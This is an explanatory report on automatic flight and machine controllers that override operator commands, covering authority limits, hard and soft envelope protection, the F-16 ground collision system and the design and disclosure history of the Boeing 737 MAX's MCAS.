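# Automatic controllers that override operator commands: what must be disclosed and how operators can override them

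## Automatic controllers, actuators and the two kinds of override

An automatic controller measures what a machine is doing and moves some part of it, such as a control surface, a brake or a motor, without waiting for a person to make each movement. Controllers mostly carry out the operator's commands, but some can also override those commands. For example, a faulty sensor may indicate that an aircraft's nose is too high, so software turns the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down. The pilot pulls back on the control column and presses a switch that turns the surface back. Five seconds later the software pushes the nose down again, and it keeps doing so for as long as the false reading lasts. *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*, a 2019 Congressional Research Service report to the US Congress, describes this software behavior in an airliner that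 a regulator had approved.

Judging such a design requires knowing how far the software could move the surface and how the pilot could stop it.

### The control loop and fly-by-wire

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the machine, a rule called the control law turns the measurements into commands, and actuators turn the commands into movement. The sensors then measure how the machine responds, and the loop repeats. On an airliner, the sensors include gyroscopes, tubes that take in air pressure to give the airspeed, and small vanes on the fuselage that line up with the airflow to give the angle of attack (roughly, the angle at which the wing meets the air).

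A very simple control law for the rudder might read

δ = −k · r

where r is the rate at which the nose swings sideways, δ is the rudder deflection and k is a constant that engineers choose. If k is half a second and the nose swings right at two degrees per second, the law commands one degree of left rudder. Nothing in the formula separates a true reading from a false one. If the sensor signals a swing that is not happening, the rudder moves just the same.

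In older aircraft, cables and rods run from the pilot's controls towards the control surfaces, and an automatic controller has to push on that linkage or move a separate surface of its own. Fly-by-wire removes the linkage. According to Airbus, computers process inputs from the pilot or autopilot and send electrical signals to the actuators at the surfaces. Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire to airliners on a large scale with the A320 in 1988, and Boeing's 777 and 787 also use it. The Congressional Research Service says that typically three computers check one another's results and the sensor data.

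In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick is one more input to the control law. The computer can pass the pilot's command on, reduce it or drop it, and no rod connects the stick to the control surfaces, so the pilot cannot overrule the computer by pulling harder. Software can also override a pilot without fly-by-wire. In the opening case, the column still moved its own control surfaces while the software moved a different one.

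### Authority

Authority is how far, how fast and how often a controller can move an actuator. How far is the easiest to state, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose designers let a controller move a tail surface by one degree at a time, at a quarter of a degree per second. A pilot who reacts within four seconds has at most one degree to correct. But if the controller can activate again after each pause, and measures its one degree from the surface's current position, ten activations can add up to ten degrees, less whatever the pilot has taken back in between. The one-degree limit then applies to each activation but does not limit the total movement over the flight. Something similar happened with the cycle in the opening case, where the recorded data end with the trim (the setting of the tail surface) almost fully nose-down.

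Controllers can also reach the limit of their authority without anyone noticing. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports flights on which an autopilot worked normally, but at the limit of its authority, for an extended period while the crew was unaware of the hazard. Ice on one wing, for example, can make the autopilot hold a steady roll command to keep the aircraft level. If the autopilot then disengages, the aircraft rolls, perhaps faster than a surprised pilot can deal with. The FAA's remedy, under the heading "bark before bite", is an alert well before the autopilot disengages.

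Operators also have authority in this sense, and they can use all of it. The revised flight control rule in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires the design to indicate to the crew whenever the primary means of control is near its limit.

### Override in two directions

The word "override" has two opposite meanings, which causes much confusion. In an automatic override, a controller limits, replaces or opposes a command that the operator is giving. The operator is whoever commands the machine, such as a pilot, driver or machine worker. In an operator override, the operator overpowers the controller, disengages it or switches it off.

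Aviation rules often use "override" more narrowly. In the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the earlier version of the same autopilot guidance, an override is a crew action to "prevent, oppose, or alter" what the autopilot is doing without first disengaging it, so pressing the disconnect button would not count. The wider sense is more useful for comparing machines, because an operator who needs to regain control has little reason to care which of the two methods achieves it. Some rules require both methods. Under the US rule for large helicopters, *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), one pilot must be able to overpower the autopilot, and there must also be a way to disengage it.

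Automatic overrides differ in what they do with the operator's command. A controller that limits a command still carries it out, up to a boundary. The standard example is envelope protection, in which control software keeps the aircraft within set limits. On Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners, these limits cover angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank and load factor (the vertical acceleration that the structure has to bear). If a pilot holds the stick fully to one side, the aircraft banks steeply but stops at the limit. Some limits are soft, meaning the pilot can exceed them with extra force or a deliberate action, while others are hard.

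Airbus reports an 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with this protection. This is the manufacturer's own figure, and it cannot show how much of the fall is due to envelope protection, because newer generations also differ from older ones in many other ways. Airbus says the protection's limits remain in place after any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. The aircraft will then carry out commands that it would previously have limited. For this reason, the FAA requires an alert when a flight control system enters a mode that significantly changes the aircraft's normal handling.

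A controller can go further and replace the operator's command, so that the actuator does something else and the command has no effect while the replacement lasts. Airbus's low-energy protection can raise engine thrust automatically, even when the pilot has set less. Some automatic throttles have a comparable "wake up" function, which engages them without a request when the speed becomes unsafe. The FAA considers this potentially acceptable, provided that the crew can see that the throttle has engaged and why.

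A controller that opposes a command lets it through but makes a second movement against it. In the opening case, the column moves one surface to raise the nose while the software moves another to lower it. The result depends on which side has more control authority left and how long the pilot can keep pulling. This is arguably the hardest form of override for an operator to diagnose, because the controls respond but the machine does not move as commanded. The FAA's guidance covers a milder version, in which a pilot pushes or pulls on the controls while the autopilot is engaged, but too lightly to disconnect it. The automatic trim should not then move against the pilot, because the aircraft could lurch when the autopilot disconnects.

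### Selected targets, warnings and failures

An autopilot that turns the aircraft while the pilot's hands are off the controls is carrying out the pilot's command, not overriding it. The pilot has entered a heading, altitude or speed on a panel, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to reach it.

A warning, such as a light, a horn or a vibrating control column, alerts the pilot without using the actuators to move a control surface. US rules have kept warning and control systems separate since 1970. Under the FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (2022), "Warning systems must not activate the control systems." A warning therefore leaves the decision about how to respond to a hazard with the pilot, while an automatic movement of the tail does not.

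Failures are harder to separate from overrides, because a broken component can move a control surface against the pilot's wishes as forcefully as software can. The FAA calls such a failure a "hardover" if it causes a large, sudden movement that the crew will normally notice at once, and a "slowover" if it may stay hidden until the aircraft is well off its path. In the 1990s, two fatal Boeing 737 accidents in the United States followed rudder movements that no pilot had commanded. The Congressional Research Service traces the suspected trigger to a momentary jam from mechanical interference. These movements were failures rather than overrides, because the rudder was not designed to make them and no control law called for them.

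The software event in the opening case is better described as an automatic override set off by a failure than as a failure itself. A sensor had failed, but the software did what its designers had written it to do when the angle of attack appeared too high. The distinction matters for disclosure because a manufacturer can tell pilots about a function it has built, but not about a jam it has not foreseen.

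### Four devices

A yaw damper is usually not an override, though it looks like one. It moves the rudder to suppress the side-to-side swinging that many jets are prone to, much as in the formula above. The FAA lists it among stability augmentation systems, which automatically make an aircraft steadier. Usually the pilot is giving no rudder command, so the damper has nothing to oppose. If the pilot does push a pedal to swing the nose, the damper slightly reduces the resulting movement, so it briefly opposes a command and meets the definition of an override. Designers keep this harmless by giving the damper only a small share of the rudder's travel and by filtering out slow, intended turns.

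An autopilot does not override the pilot while it follows a target, but it can do so in two situations. The first is speed protection. *Flight guidance system*, the eCFR's autopilot rule for large airplanes, requires a means of preventing the system from steering to an unsafe speed. If a pilot selects a climb that is too steep for the available thrust and the autopilot lowers the nose to maintain airspeed, it has replaced the selected climb with its own. The second situation arises when the pilot takes hold of the controls while the autopilot is still engaged. The autopilot should then disengage once the force is large enough to show intent, and some aircraft types have used a threshold of 25 pounds at the column outside the approach phase. In 1994, an Airbus A300-600 stalled near Nagoya during an abandoned landing, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. The crew had accidentally activated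 the go-around mode, and the aircraft lacked a software upgrade that would have disengaged the automation when a pilot pushed the column forward.

Automatic emergency braking in a car uses radar or a camera to detect an obstacle, and it applies the brakes if a collision seems close. This is an override only if the driver is pressing a pedal. If the driver is pressing the accelerator, the system replaces a command to go with braking. If the driver is braking lightly, the system substitutes a stronger braking command, which still fits the definition, though few drivers would resent it. A driver who is touching neither pedal has given no command to override. That driver may want the car to roll on, but the pedal positions would be the same if the driver were inattentive, which is the situation engineers built the system for.

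The guard interlock on an industrial machine is the simplest of the four. A switch cuts power to the drive when someone opens the guard, and the start button does nothing while the guard is open. If a worker presses the button then, the interlock replaces the command "run" with "stop". This makes it an automatic override, although its control law has a single yes-or-no input and may not involve a computer. Unlike with the aircraft examples, the designers don't want operators to be able to override it, so the worker has to close the guard to use the machine again.

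### Certification and learned controllers

A regulator must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft may enter service. This approval, the type certificate, follows a process of review, inspection and testing called type certification, and a supplemental type certificate can cover a later modification. The evidence includes a system safety assessment, which the FAA defines as a structured process for identifying the risks in the design of aircraft systems and showing that the systems meet safety requirements. The assessment examines failure conditions, which are the effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people aboard. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition must be. For autopilots, the FAA suggests that applicants consider both unintended commands and the inability to disengage, so losing the operator override counts as a failure in itself.

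*CS 25.671 General*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rule on flight controls, applies to systems that only assist the pilot (trim, artificial feel and stability augmentation) as well as to the primary controls.

These ideas were developed for control laws that engineers write by hand. In the rudder formula, an engineer chose k and can explain the choice. For a learned controller, engineers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, often a neural network, and a training program sets those numbers so that the output fits recorded data or scores well in simulation. The controller still sits between sensor and actuator, and authority and override mean the same thing. But nobody has written down the conditions under which it will act, so engineers may have to test it before they can tell pilots when it will oppose them.

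## When a controller may act against a command

Designers who let a controller act against an operator's command need a justification, because the operator remains responsible for the machine. The usual justification has four premises: the command would lead to serious harm, the operator cannot notice the danger or react in time, the controller detects the danger reliably, and a false activation does less harm than the accident the controller is meant to prevent. All four must hold for the same function on the same machine, and people have disputed each of them.

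### The premises and the objections to them

Designers usually express serious harm as a limit, such as a maximum bank angle or load factor. (At a load factor of 2.5 g, the wings carry two and a half times the aircraft's weight.) But exceeding a limit doesn't always cause harm. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) gives the design load for airliners as 2.5 g, with a 50% safety factor on top, so the structure should bear about 3.75 g. Exceeding the limit may also be less harmful than the alternative, such as hitting a mountain.

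The best evidence that operators sometimes cannot react in time comes from fighter aircraft. Amy Burns, a program manager at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six different systems to warn pilots of a collision with the ground, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains why. Some pilots missed the warnings because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious from high g. Others had learned to ignore them, because a warning early enough to leave time to react often comes when there is no real danger. Extra training did not help either. However, this evidence covers only one hazard and one kind of flying. An airliner has two pilots who rarely experience high g, and a pilot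 looking out of the window may know something that no sensor measures.

Reliable detection depends on accurate sensor data, and protection functions have acted on false data in several accidents. Even with perfect data, a control law covers only the situations its designers thought of.

Whether false activations do less harm than the accidents prevented is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that D is the number of accidents that would happen without the controller over some period, s is the share it prevents, and F is the number of times it activates without need. If an accident costs A and a false activation costs a on average, the override is worth having when

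s · D · A > F · a

If a fleet would otherwise have two accidents in a million flight hours, a controller that prevents 90% of them prevents 1.8 accidents. If it also activates 180 times without need, it reduces total harm only if the average false activation does less than a hundredth of the harm of an accident. This may well be true at cruising altitude, but it may not be just after takeoff, when lowering the nose for a few seconds can destroy the aircraft. The average harm can therefore look acceptable even when the harm in one phase of flight is not.

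The UK's Civil Aviation Authority accepts the argument for some drones and makes automatic override compulsory. Its *OSO 18* requires drones in a middle risk class to have protection that prevents any single input by the remote pilot from taking the drone outside its flight envelope. In higher classes, the protection must cope with several wrong inputs, including in emergencies. The guidance classes any input that takes the drone outside its envelope as human error and makes no exception for a pilot who had a good reason. That is easier to accept for a drone, because no one is aboard who could be saved by exceeding a limit.

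### Stick pushers

A stick pusher prevents a stall, in which air stops following the wing's upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. When the angle of attack gets too high, an actuator pushes the control column forward to lower the nose, even if the pilot is pulling back. Designers fit stick pushers mainly to aircraft whose stalls are hard to recognize or recover from. On some aircraft with the tailplane on top of the fin, for example, disturbed air from a stalled wing can envelop the tailplane and prevent the pilot from lowering the nose.

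The argument for letting a stick pusher override the pilot is strong because a stall can cause severe harm, and once it has developed it may be too late for the pilot to react. The pilot can also clearly feel the override, as the column moves forward in their hands, usually after vibrating as a warning. The weak point is detection. A faulty angle-of-attack reading can trigger a push close to the ground, which is a good reason to give pilots a quick way to stop it. Evans reports that one button on the Embraer EMB-145's control yoke disables the pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim, and that the captain of the Canadair regional jet has a toggle switch beside the knee.

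### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have hard limits. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) for the Airbus A380, which set extra requirements for design features that the ordinary rules do not cover, describe these limits. In normal operation, the flight control system prevents bank angles above 67 degrees and keeps the nose between 30 degrees up and 15 degrees down. It also keeps the load factor within the structure's design limits, and the pilot cannot override this.

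A pilot reaches these limits without much force. Moving the A380's sidestick sideways commands a rate of roll, and pulling it back commands a load factor. With the stick fully back, the aircraft delivers as much g as the limits allow, and there is nothing more to pull. The bank limit has a gentler approach. Up to 33 degrees, the aircraft stays banked when the pilot centers the stick, but beyond that it tends to roll back, so the pilot has to keep holding the stick over. The bank and load limits also fit together. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of

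n = 1 / cos φ

which is about 2.56 g at 67 degrees. A steeper level turn would therefore exceed the design load anyway.

The Boeing 777 has soft limits. As the pilot approaches a threshold, audible and visual warnings come on and the controls become heavier. A pilot who keeps pulling can exceed 2.5 g, up to whatever the wing can produce and the structure can bear. Evans adds that a protected switch gives the 777 pilot direct control.

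The argument for hard limits is that pilots can use the full range within them without having to be careful. In an emergency they can pull the stick fully back at once, and the computers prevent a stall and keep the wing from being overstressed. John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, told Evans that flying this way does not take a test pilot's skills. Few airline pilots come near 2.5 g in training, so he saw no reason to let them go beyond it. The argument for soft limits is that the pilot is ultimately responsible and may face a situation the designers did not foresee. Lauber conceded that such situations probably exist.

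### Pulling more than 2.5 g to avoid terrain

A hard limit is most difficult to justify when a pilot sees high ground ahead and wants to pull up more sharply than the software allows. Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who directed aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, observed that excessive g may damage an aircraft, but its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact." He proposed a sidestick switch that would raise the limit to 3 g with one press and 3.5 g with a second.

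How much would the extra g be worth? If an aircraft descends at angle γ and speed v, and the pilot pulls out along a circular arc at load factor n, the height lost is roughly

h = v² (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1) g)

At 150 meters per second (about 290 knots) in a 10-degree descent, this gives a height loss of 23 meters at 2.5 g and 14 meters at 3.5 g. The switch would therefore save about 9 meters (30 feet), or about 37 meters (120 feet) in a 20-degree descent. These savings matter because Evans puts the margin between survival and death in most terrain collisions at about 100 feet.

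But hesitation is one of two things that reduce the benefit. In the 10-degree descent, the aircraft descends 26 meters every second, so a pilot who spends a third of a second wondering how hard to pull loses as much height as the switch would save. This supports Airbus's case for a stick that the pilot can simply pull to the stop. On Airbus aircraft, a full pull also retracts the speed brakes and applies takeoff thrust.

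The wing must also be able to produce the extra lift. The maximum load factor before a stall is about (v/vₛ)², where vₛ is the stall speed in level flight. At 1.3 times the stall speed, the wing stalls at about 1.7 g, well short of Airbus's 2.5 g limit. An aircraft must fly at nearly 1.6 times its stall speed before that limit matters, and at almost 1.9 times to reach 3.5 g. An aircraft slowing down to land would therefore gain nothing from Rogers's switch. Lauber warned that another half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall," and said there were no data on which to base training for the switch.

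The figures support Rogers's case more strongly in steep, fast dives. His supporters cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that lost control over the Pacific in 1985, after an engine problem, and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet. The crew exceeded 5 g during the dive. The aircraft lost its whole left elevator and most of the right one, but it landed safely in San Francisco. Lauber replied that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed, and so would never have entered the dive.

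The accident is weaker evidence than either side suggests. It shows that one airframe survived 5 g, but not that the crew needed 5 g to recover. Lauber's reply depends on the protection working as intended, but Rogers pointed out that Airbus also wrote a control law for abnormal attitudes, so its engineers evidently expected aircraft to exceed the limits sometimes. According to the FAA, Airbus's research found that pilots rarely if ever use the extra g to avoid collisions. The research also found that other features of the flight control system would have prevented most, if not all, of the recorded upsets in which pilots exceeded the design load. A hard limit seems to be only a small disadvantage in a typical terrain escape. The case for a soft limit rests on rare upsets that protection has failed to prevent.

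### What the FAA requires of envelope protection

The FAA has not chosen between the two designs. Its conditions for the A380 set the minimum that the pilot must still be able to do, and a note says they do not require a load factor limit at all. If a manufacturer sets the limit beyond the structure's design load, the note calls for a "very positive tactile feel" in the controls as a deterrent, which amounts to a soft limit.

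The conditions first require that protection begin smoothly, in a way that suits the maneuver and the phase of flight, and that the pilot still be able to change the aircraft's path, speed or attitude as needed. A sudden onset could startle the pilot or load the structure just as the aircraft reaches a limit. When several protections act together, for instance because the aircraft is both steeply banked and too fast, "adverse coupling or adverse priority must not result."

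The positive load factor limit must be at least 2.5 g in normal operation, or 2.0 g with the flaps and other high-lift devices extended. The pitch and roll limits "must not restrict or prevent attaining roll angles up to 65 degrees," or the pitch attitudes needed in an emergency. Airbus's roll limit is 67 degrees, two degrees above the required minimum.

Failures, including sensor failures, must not tighten a limit so much that the pilot cannot maneuver the aircraft safely. The FAA also requires the system to alert the crew if a failure changes the limits, unless that failure is extremely improbable. If the aircraft has already left the protected envelope, the protection "must not hinder airplane recovery." The FAA had left this last requirement out of its draft by mistake and restored it after Boeing, the only company to comment, pointed out the omission.

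Envelope protection also lets manufacturers omit or reduce other safeguards, which makes its failure more serious. The A380 needs no separate stall warning in normal operation, because the protection prevents stalls, but it must have one for failures that disable the protection. Airbus also used high-speed protection to justify a smaller margin between the design cruising speed and the design dive speed, for which engineers must show that the structure is safe. In return, the FAA required the protection to fail less than once in 100,000 flight hours. It accepted up to one failure in 1,000 hours if the system alerts the pilots, the flight manual tells them to slow down and the aircraft does not take off with the protection already broken.

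The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2013) for the Embraer EMB-550, a business jet, repeat the requirements on onset and failures almost word for word, so the general wording is not specific to Airbus. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the Airbus A321neo XLR replaced the numbers with general requirements, such as that protection must not "unduly limit the maneuvering capability of the airplane." The FAA acknowledges that protection can restrict maneuvers and may introduce unfamiliar behavior, but considers the level of safety unchanged. The new wording can cover designs that the old numbers did not fit, though "unduly" leaves more to the judgment of whoever approves the aircraft. The only outside comment came from Rogers's association, which supported the conditions. Because the conditions allow both kinds of limits, this support doesn't mean that the association had come to prefer hard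 ones.

### Do the accident figures support Airbus?

Much of the 89% fall in loss-of-control accidents that Airbus reports may be due to changes between aircraft generations other than envelope protection. Newer airliners have more reliable engines and instruments, clearer displays of attitude and speed, and better detection of wind shear. Over the same decades, simulators improved and airlines paid more attention to upsets in training.

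The figure covers the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection, and Airbus includes the Boeing 777 and 787, which have soft limits. It therefore would not show that hard limits are better than soft ones, even if protection accounted for the whole fall. A direct comparison of the two designs would have few accidents to draw on. If two equally safe fleets flew the same number of flights and had four loss-of-control accidents between them, the accidents would split three to one or more unevenly about 63% of the time.

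Studying accidents one by one would be more informative. For each accident in an older aircraft, investigators could ask which protection, if any, would have changed the outcome. They could then subtract the accidents to which protection contributed. Airbus's research on upsets did the first step, but an independent group would need to repeat it.

### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is probably the clearest success for automatic override, and its designers dealt with false activations before anything else. Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive if a recovery might harm the aircraft or disrupt the mission, even if the recovery might have prevented a collision.

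The system waits as long as it can before intervening, to avoid interfering with the pilot. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment, rolling to wings level and then pulling up at 5 g. It also scans a fan-shaped area ahead on a digital terrain map, bending the area into the turn if the aircraft is turning. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a simple side-view profile of the ground. The system commands a recovery only when the predicted path touches this profile, and it returns control to the pilot afterwards. Separate monitors check that the navigation data and other components are reliable enough for a safe recovery.

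*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how developers determined how late the system should intervene. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold, and rated their anxiety at that moment. This showed how close to impact a recovery would have to begin for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The system has to activate between that point and the last moment at which a maximum-performance recovery would still clear the ground, an interval called the "nuisance budget." Earlier designs had used height above the ground, which doesn't account for how fast the aircraft is approaching it.

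*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) expresses a similar idea as a mathematical condition. An activation is nuisance-free only if at least one control input reaches its maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground, because a recovery that never needs full control could have started later.

Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off. Two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other as the system nears activation, so an attentive pilot can maneuver first. Accounts differ on what pilots can do during the recovery. Space Daily's *NASA-Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot In Fourth Confirmed Rescue* reports that the system locks the pilot's controls, and Griffin and colleagues confirm that it must at times cancel the pilot's inputs. But the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science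 that in two cases over a Nevada training range, pilots who had passed out from high g-forces regained consciousness during the pull-up and assisted in the recovery. The system therefore does not seem to lock pilots out completely, and designers of such systems generally require that the pilot be able to intervene.

The system's record is good. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* credits it with saving 10 F-16s and 11 pilots between 2014 and July 2020. A later press count, in EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, gives 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. That judgment is fairly secure when the pilot was unconscious, but less so when a disoriented pilot might still have recovered. In one of the Nevada cases, the system activated at about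 2,600 feet, a height that an aircraft falling at 250 meters per second covers in only about three seconds.

Neither count comes with a figure for unwanted activations in service, so F, the number of false activations in the inequality above, remains unknown. Some indirect evidence is encouraging. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system chiefly because it avoided false alarms, but they were a small group with unusual expertise and had seen the system in tests rather than in years of squadron flying. After a 2010 project with more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, engineers adjusted the predictions and altitude buffers, partly to reduce nuisance activations, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots may trust the system so much that they fly more aggressively and rely on it to save them.

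NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, reports that some engineers see no reason why airliners could not have a similar system, but that pilots are adamant about keeping final authority. By the pull-out formula, an airliner limited to 2.5 g loses almost 2.7 times as much height as an F-16 pulling 5 g at the same speed and descent angle. Its system would therefore have to activate earlier, which is a problem because airliners deliberately fly towards the ground at the end of every flight.

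## MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on the Boeing 737 MAX, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a false reading. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. The fullest account of how Boeing developed MCAS is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its judgments about motive call for some caution, but it quotes Boeing's records at length.

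### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011, Boeing decided to compete with Airbus's more efficient A320 by modifying the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low on the ground, so the larger engines had to go further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. In a wind-up turn, a test maneuver in which the pilot steadily tightens a fast turn, the control column became easier to pull. US rules prohibit this because the pilot could easily pull too far and stall. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software.

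MCAS moves the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that sets the aircraft's trim. The pilot's control column moves the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer turns nose-down while the pilot is pulling the column, the pilot has to pull harder for the same maneuver, which restores the required feel. The FAA (2020) says in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that the aircraft would not meet FAA rules without MCAS.

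Some critics consider the problem more serious. Gregory Travis, a software engineer and private pilot whom the House Committee quotes, called the 737 MAX a "dynamically unstable airframe." In the FAA's later tests, the basic stall characteristics met the rules both with and without MCAS, which does not fit this description well.

A stick pusher or a ground collision system prevents an accident when it activates correctly, whereas MCAS mostly gave the control column the right feel in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet. Its safety benefit was therefore small. When accidents prevented are weighed against false activations, as earlier in this report, even a few harmful false activations would have been too many.

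### How far, how fast and how often MCAS could act

MCAS activated when the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, but only if the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. Birds and ground equipment can damage these sensors. CNN, which the House Committee cites, found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. That is few for the number of flights, but a single failure was enough to trigger MCAS.

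As first designed, MCAS activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees (some accounts give 0.55). In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing more than quadrupled the maximum movement, to 2.5 degrees. A slow approach to a stall does not involve high g-force, so the g-force condition could not apply there, and the angle of attack became the main safeguard against activation at the wrong time.

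The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, according to the message Boeing sent to airlines after the first crash. A full command therefore took a little over nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt the command with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, but releasing that switch also reset MCAS. If the sensor still read high, MCAS issued a new command five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer a set amount from its current position, so successive commands could add up, as in the earlier example of a one-degree limit.

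Pulling back on the control column stopped other automatic trim on the 737, but not MCAS. Switches at the base of the column cut off electric trim when the pilot pulled or pushed the column against the trim. This is a natural way to override a trim fault, because a pilot will pull back anyway when the airplane's nose drops. But MCAS had to work during maneuvers in which the pilot was already pulling back, and the switches would have turned it off, so Boeing bypassed them for MCAS.

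On Boeing's KC-46, a military tanker with an earlier version of MCAS, pilots could stop the system by pulling back on the control column. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and had less authority than the version on the 737 MAX. On the 737 MAX, the pilot had to trim against each command or turn off electric trim with two cutout switches between the seats.

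### Concerns inside Boeing

In November 2012, Boeing tested an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator. One pilot, working with a colleague, recognized it and responded in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic because the aircraft had gained too much speed. An engineer then asked whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would not recognize the failure in time and rate it as catastrophic. Boeing kept the less severe rating of hazardous, on the assumption that trained pilots would be working together, and did not consider a second sensor necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later criticized the assumptions about pilots that such ratings relied on.

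Boeing also considered a cockpit light that would come on when MCAS failed to activate. The light would not have warned pilots of an activation caused by a false reading, but it would have made every 737 MAX pilot aware that MCAS existed. According to a 2014 internal email, a failure would be rated minor with such an indication and major without one. Boeing dropped the separate light, and its then chief engineer for commercial aircraft later explained that the existing speed trim failure light covered the function.

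In December 2015, an engineer who also did certification work for the FAA asked whether one failed sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot found that MCAS kept countering his attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer asked a colleague whether this was a safety issue. The colleague thought not, but conceded that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the trim badly wrong, which is close to what happened in both accidents.

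Boeing's engineers and pilots met that month and decided that false sensor data did not require a redesign. Boeing told the House Committee that the group had expected crews to handle repeated activations with well-understood techniques. The group considered repeated activation no worse than a single one, which is true only if the pilot fully corrects each movement before the next. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the design, told the committee that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the ten-second response.

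### What Boeing told the FAA, airlines and pilots

Boeing told the FAA's engineers about MCAS, but mostly as part of the 737's existing speed trim system, which moves the stabilizer as the airspeed changes. MCAS was technically an extension of that system. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees decided to use the name MCAS internally and to describe the function externally as an addition to speed trim. According to an email about the meeting, emphasizing that the function was new could bring "greater certification and training impact." A Boeing employee authorized to do certification work on the FAA's behalf agreed with the decision.

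Boeing's lawyers deny that the company hid anything. They told the committee in 2020 that employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had explicitly called it new. Boeing also says that it told regulators many times that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version during certification flights. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, some of which described it as new.

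An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that separate groups had each received only fragments of the information about MCAS. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. The panel thought FAA specialists who understood the whole function would probably have asked for an issue paper, a document that sets out an unusual design question and how to resolve it. Preparing one would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers for the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS.

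The FAA had at first kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated both to Boeing in the last months before certification, which made the FAA less likely to notice problems. After the first accident, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had supplied but no breach of the rules. On this evidence, Boeing is right that it disclosed the existence of MCAS. The critics' stronger point is that Boeing did not give the regulator a single account of what triggers MCAS, how much control it has over the aircraft and how it can fail, which a regulator needs.

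The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft, knew even less. Boeing wanted 737 pilots to move to the MAX with no more than "Level B" training, which they can complete on a computer without a simulator. On the morning of March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved the MCAS redesign. A few hours later, Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked an official in the group to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope." The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

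Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the omission by saying that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft and leave out details that are not useful to them. Limiting detail is reasonable in general, since a pilot cannot look through pages of system theory in an emergency, but pilots who do not know about MCAS cannot recognize it when it goes wrong. Indonesian investigators noted that crews might mistake it for the slower speed trim system. The 2013 records also list cost as a reason to avoid the name, because every new term could mean changes to manuals and training.

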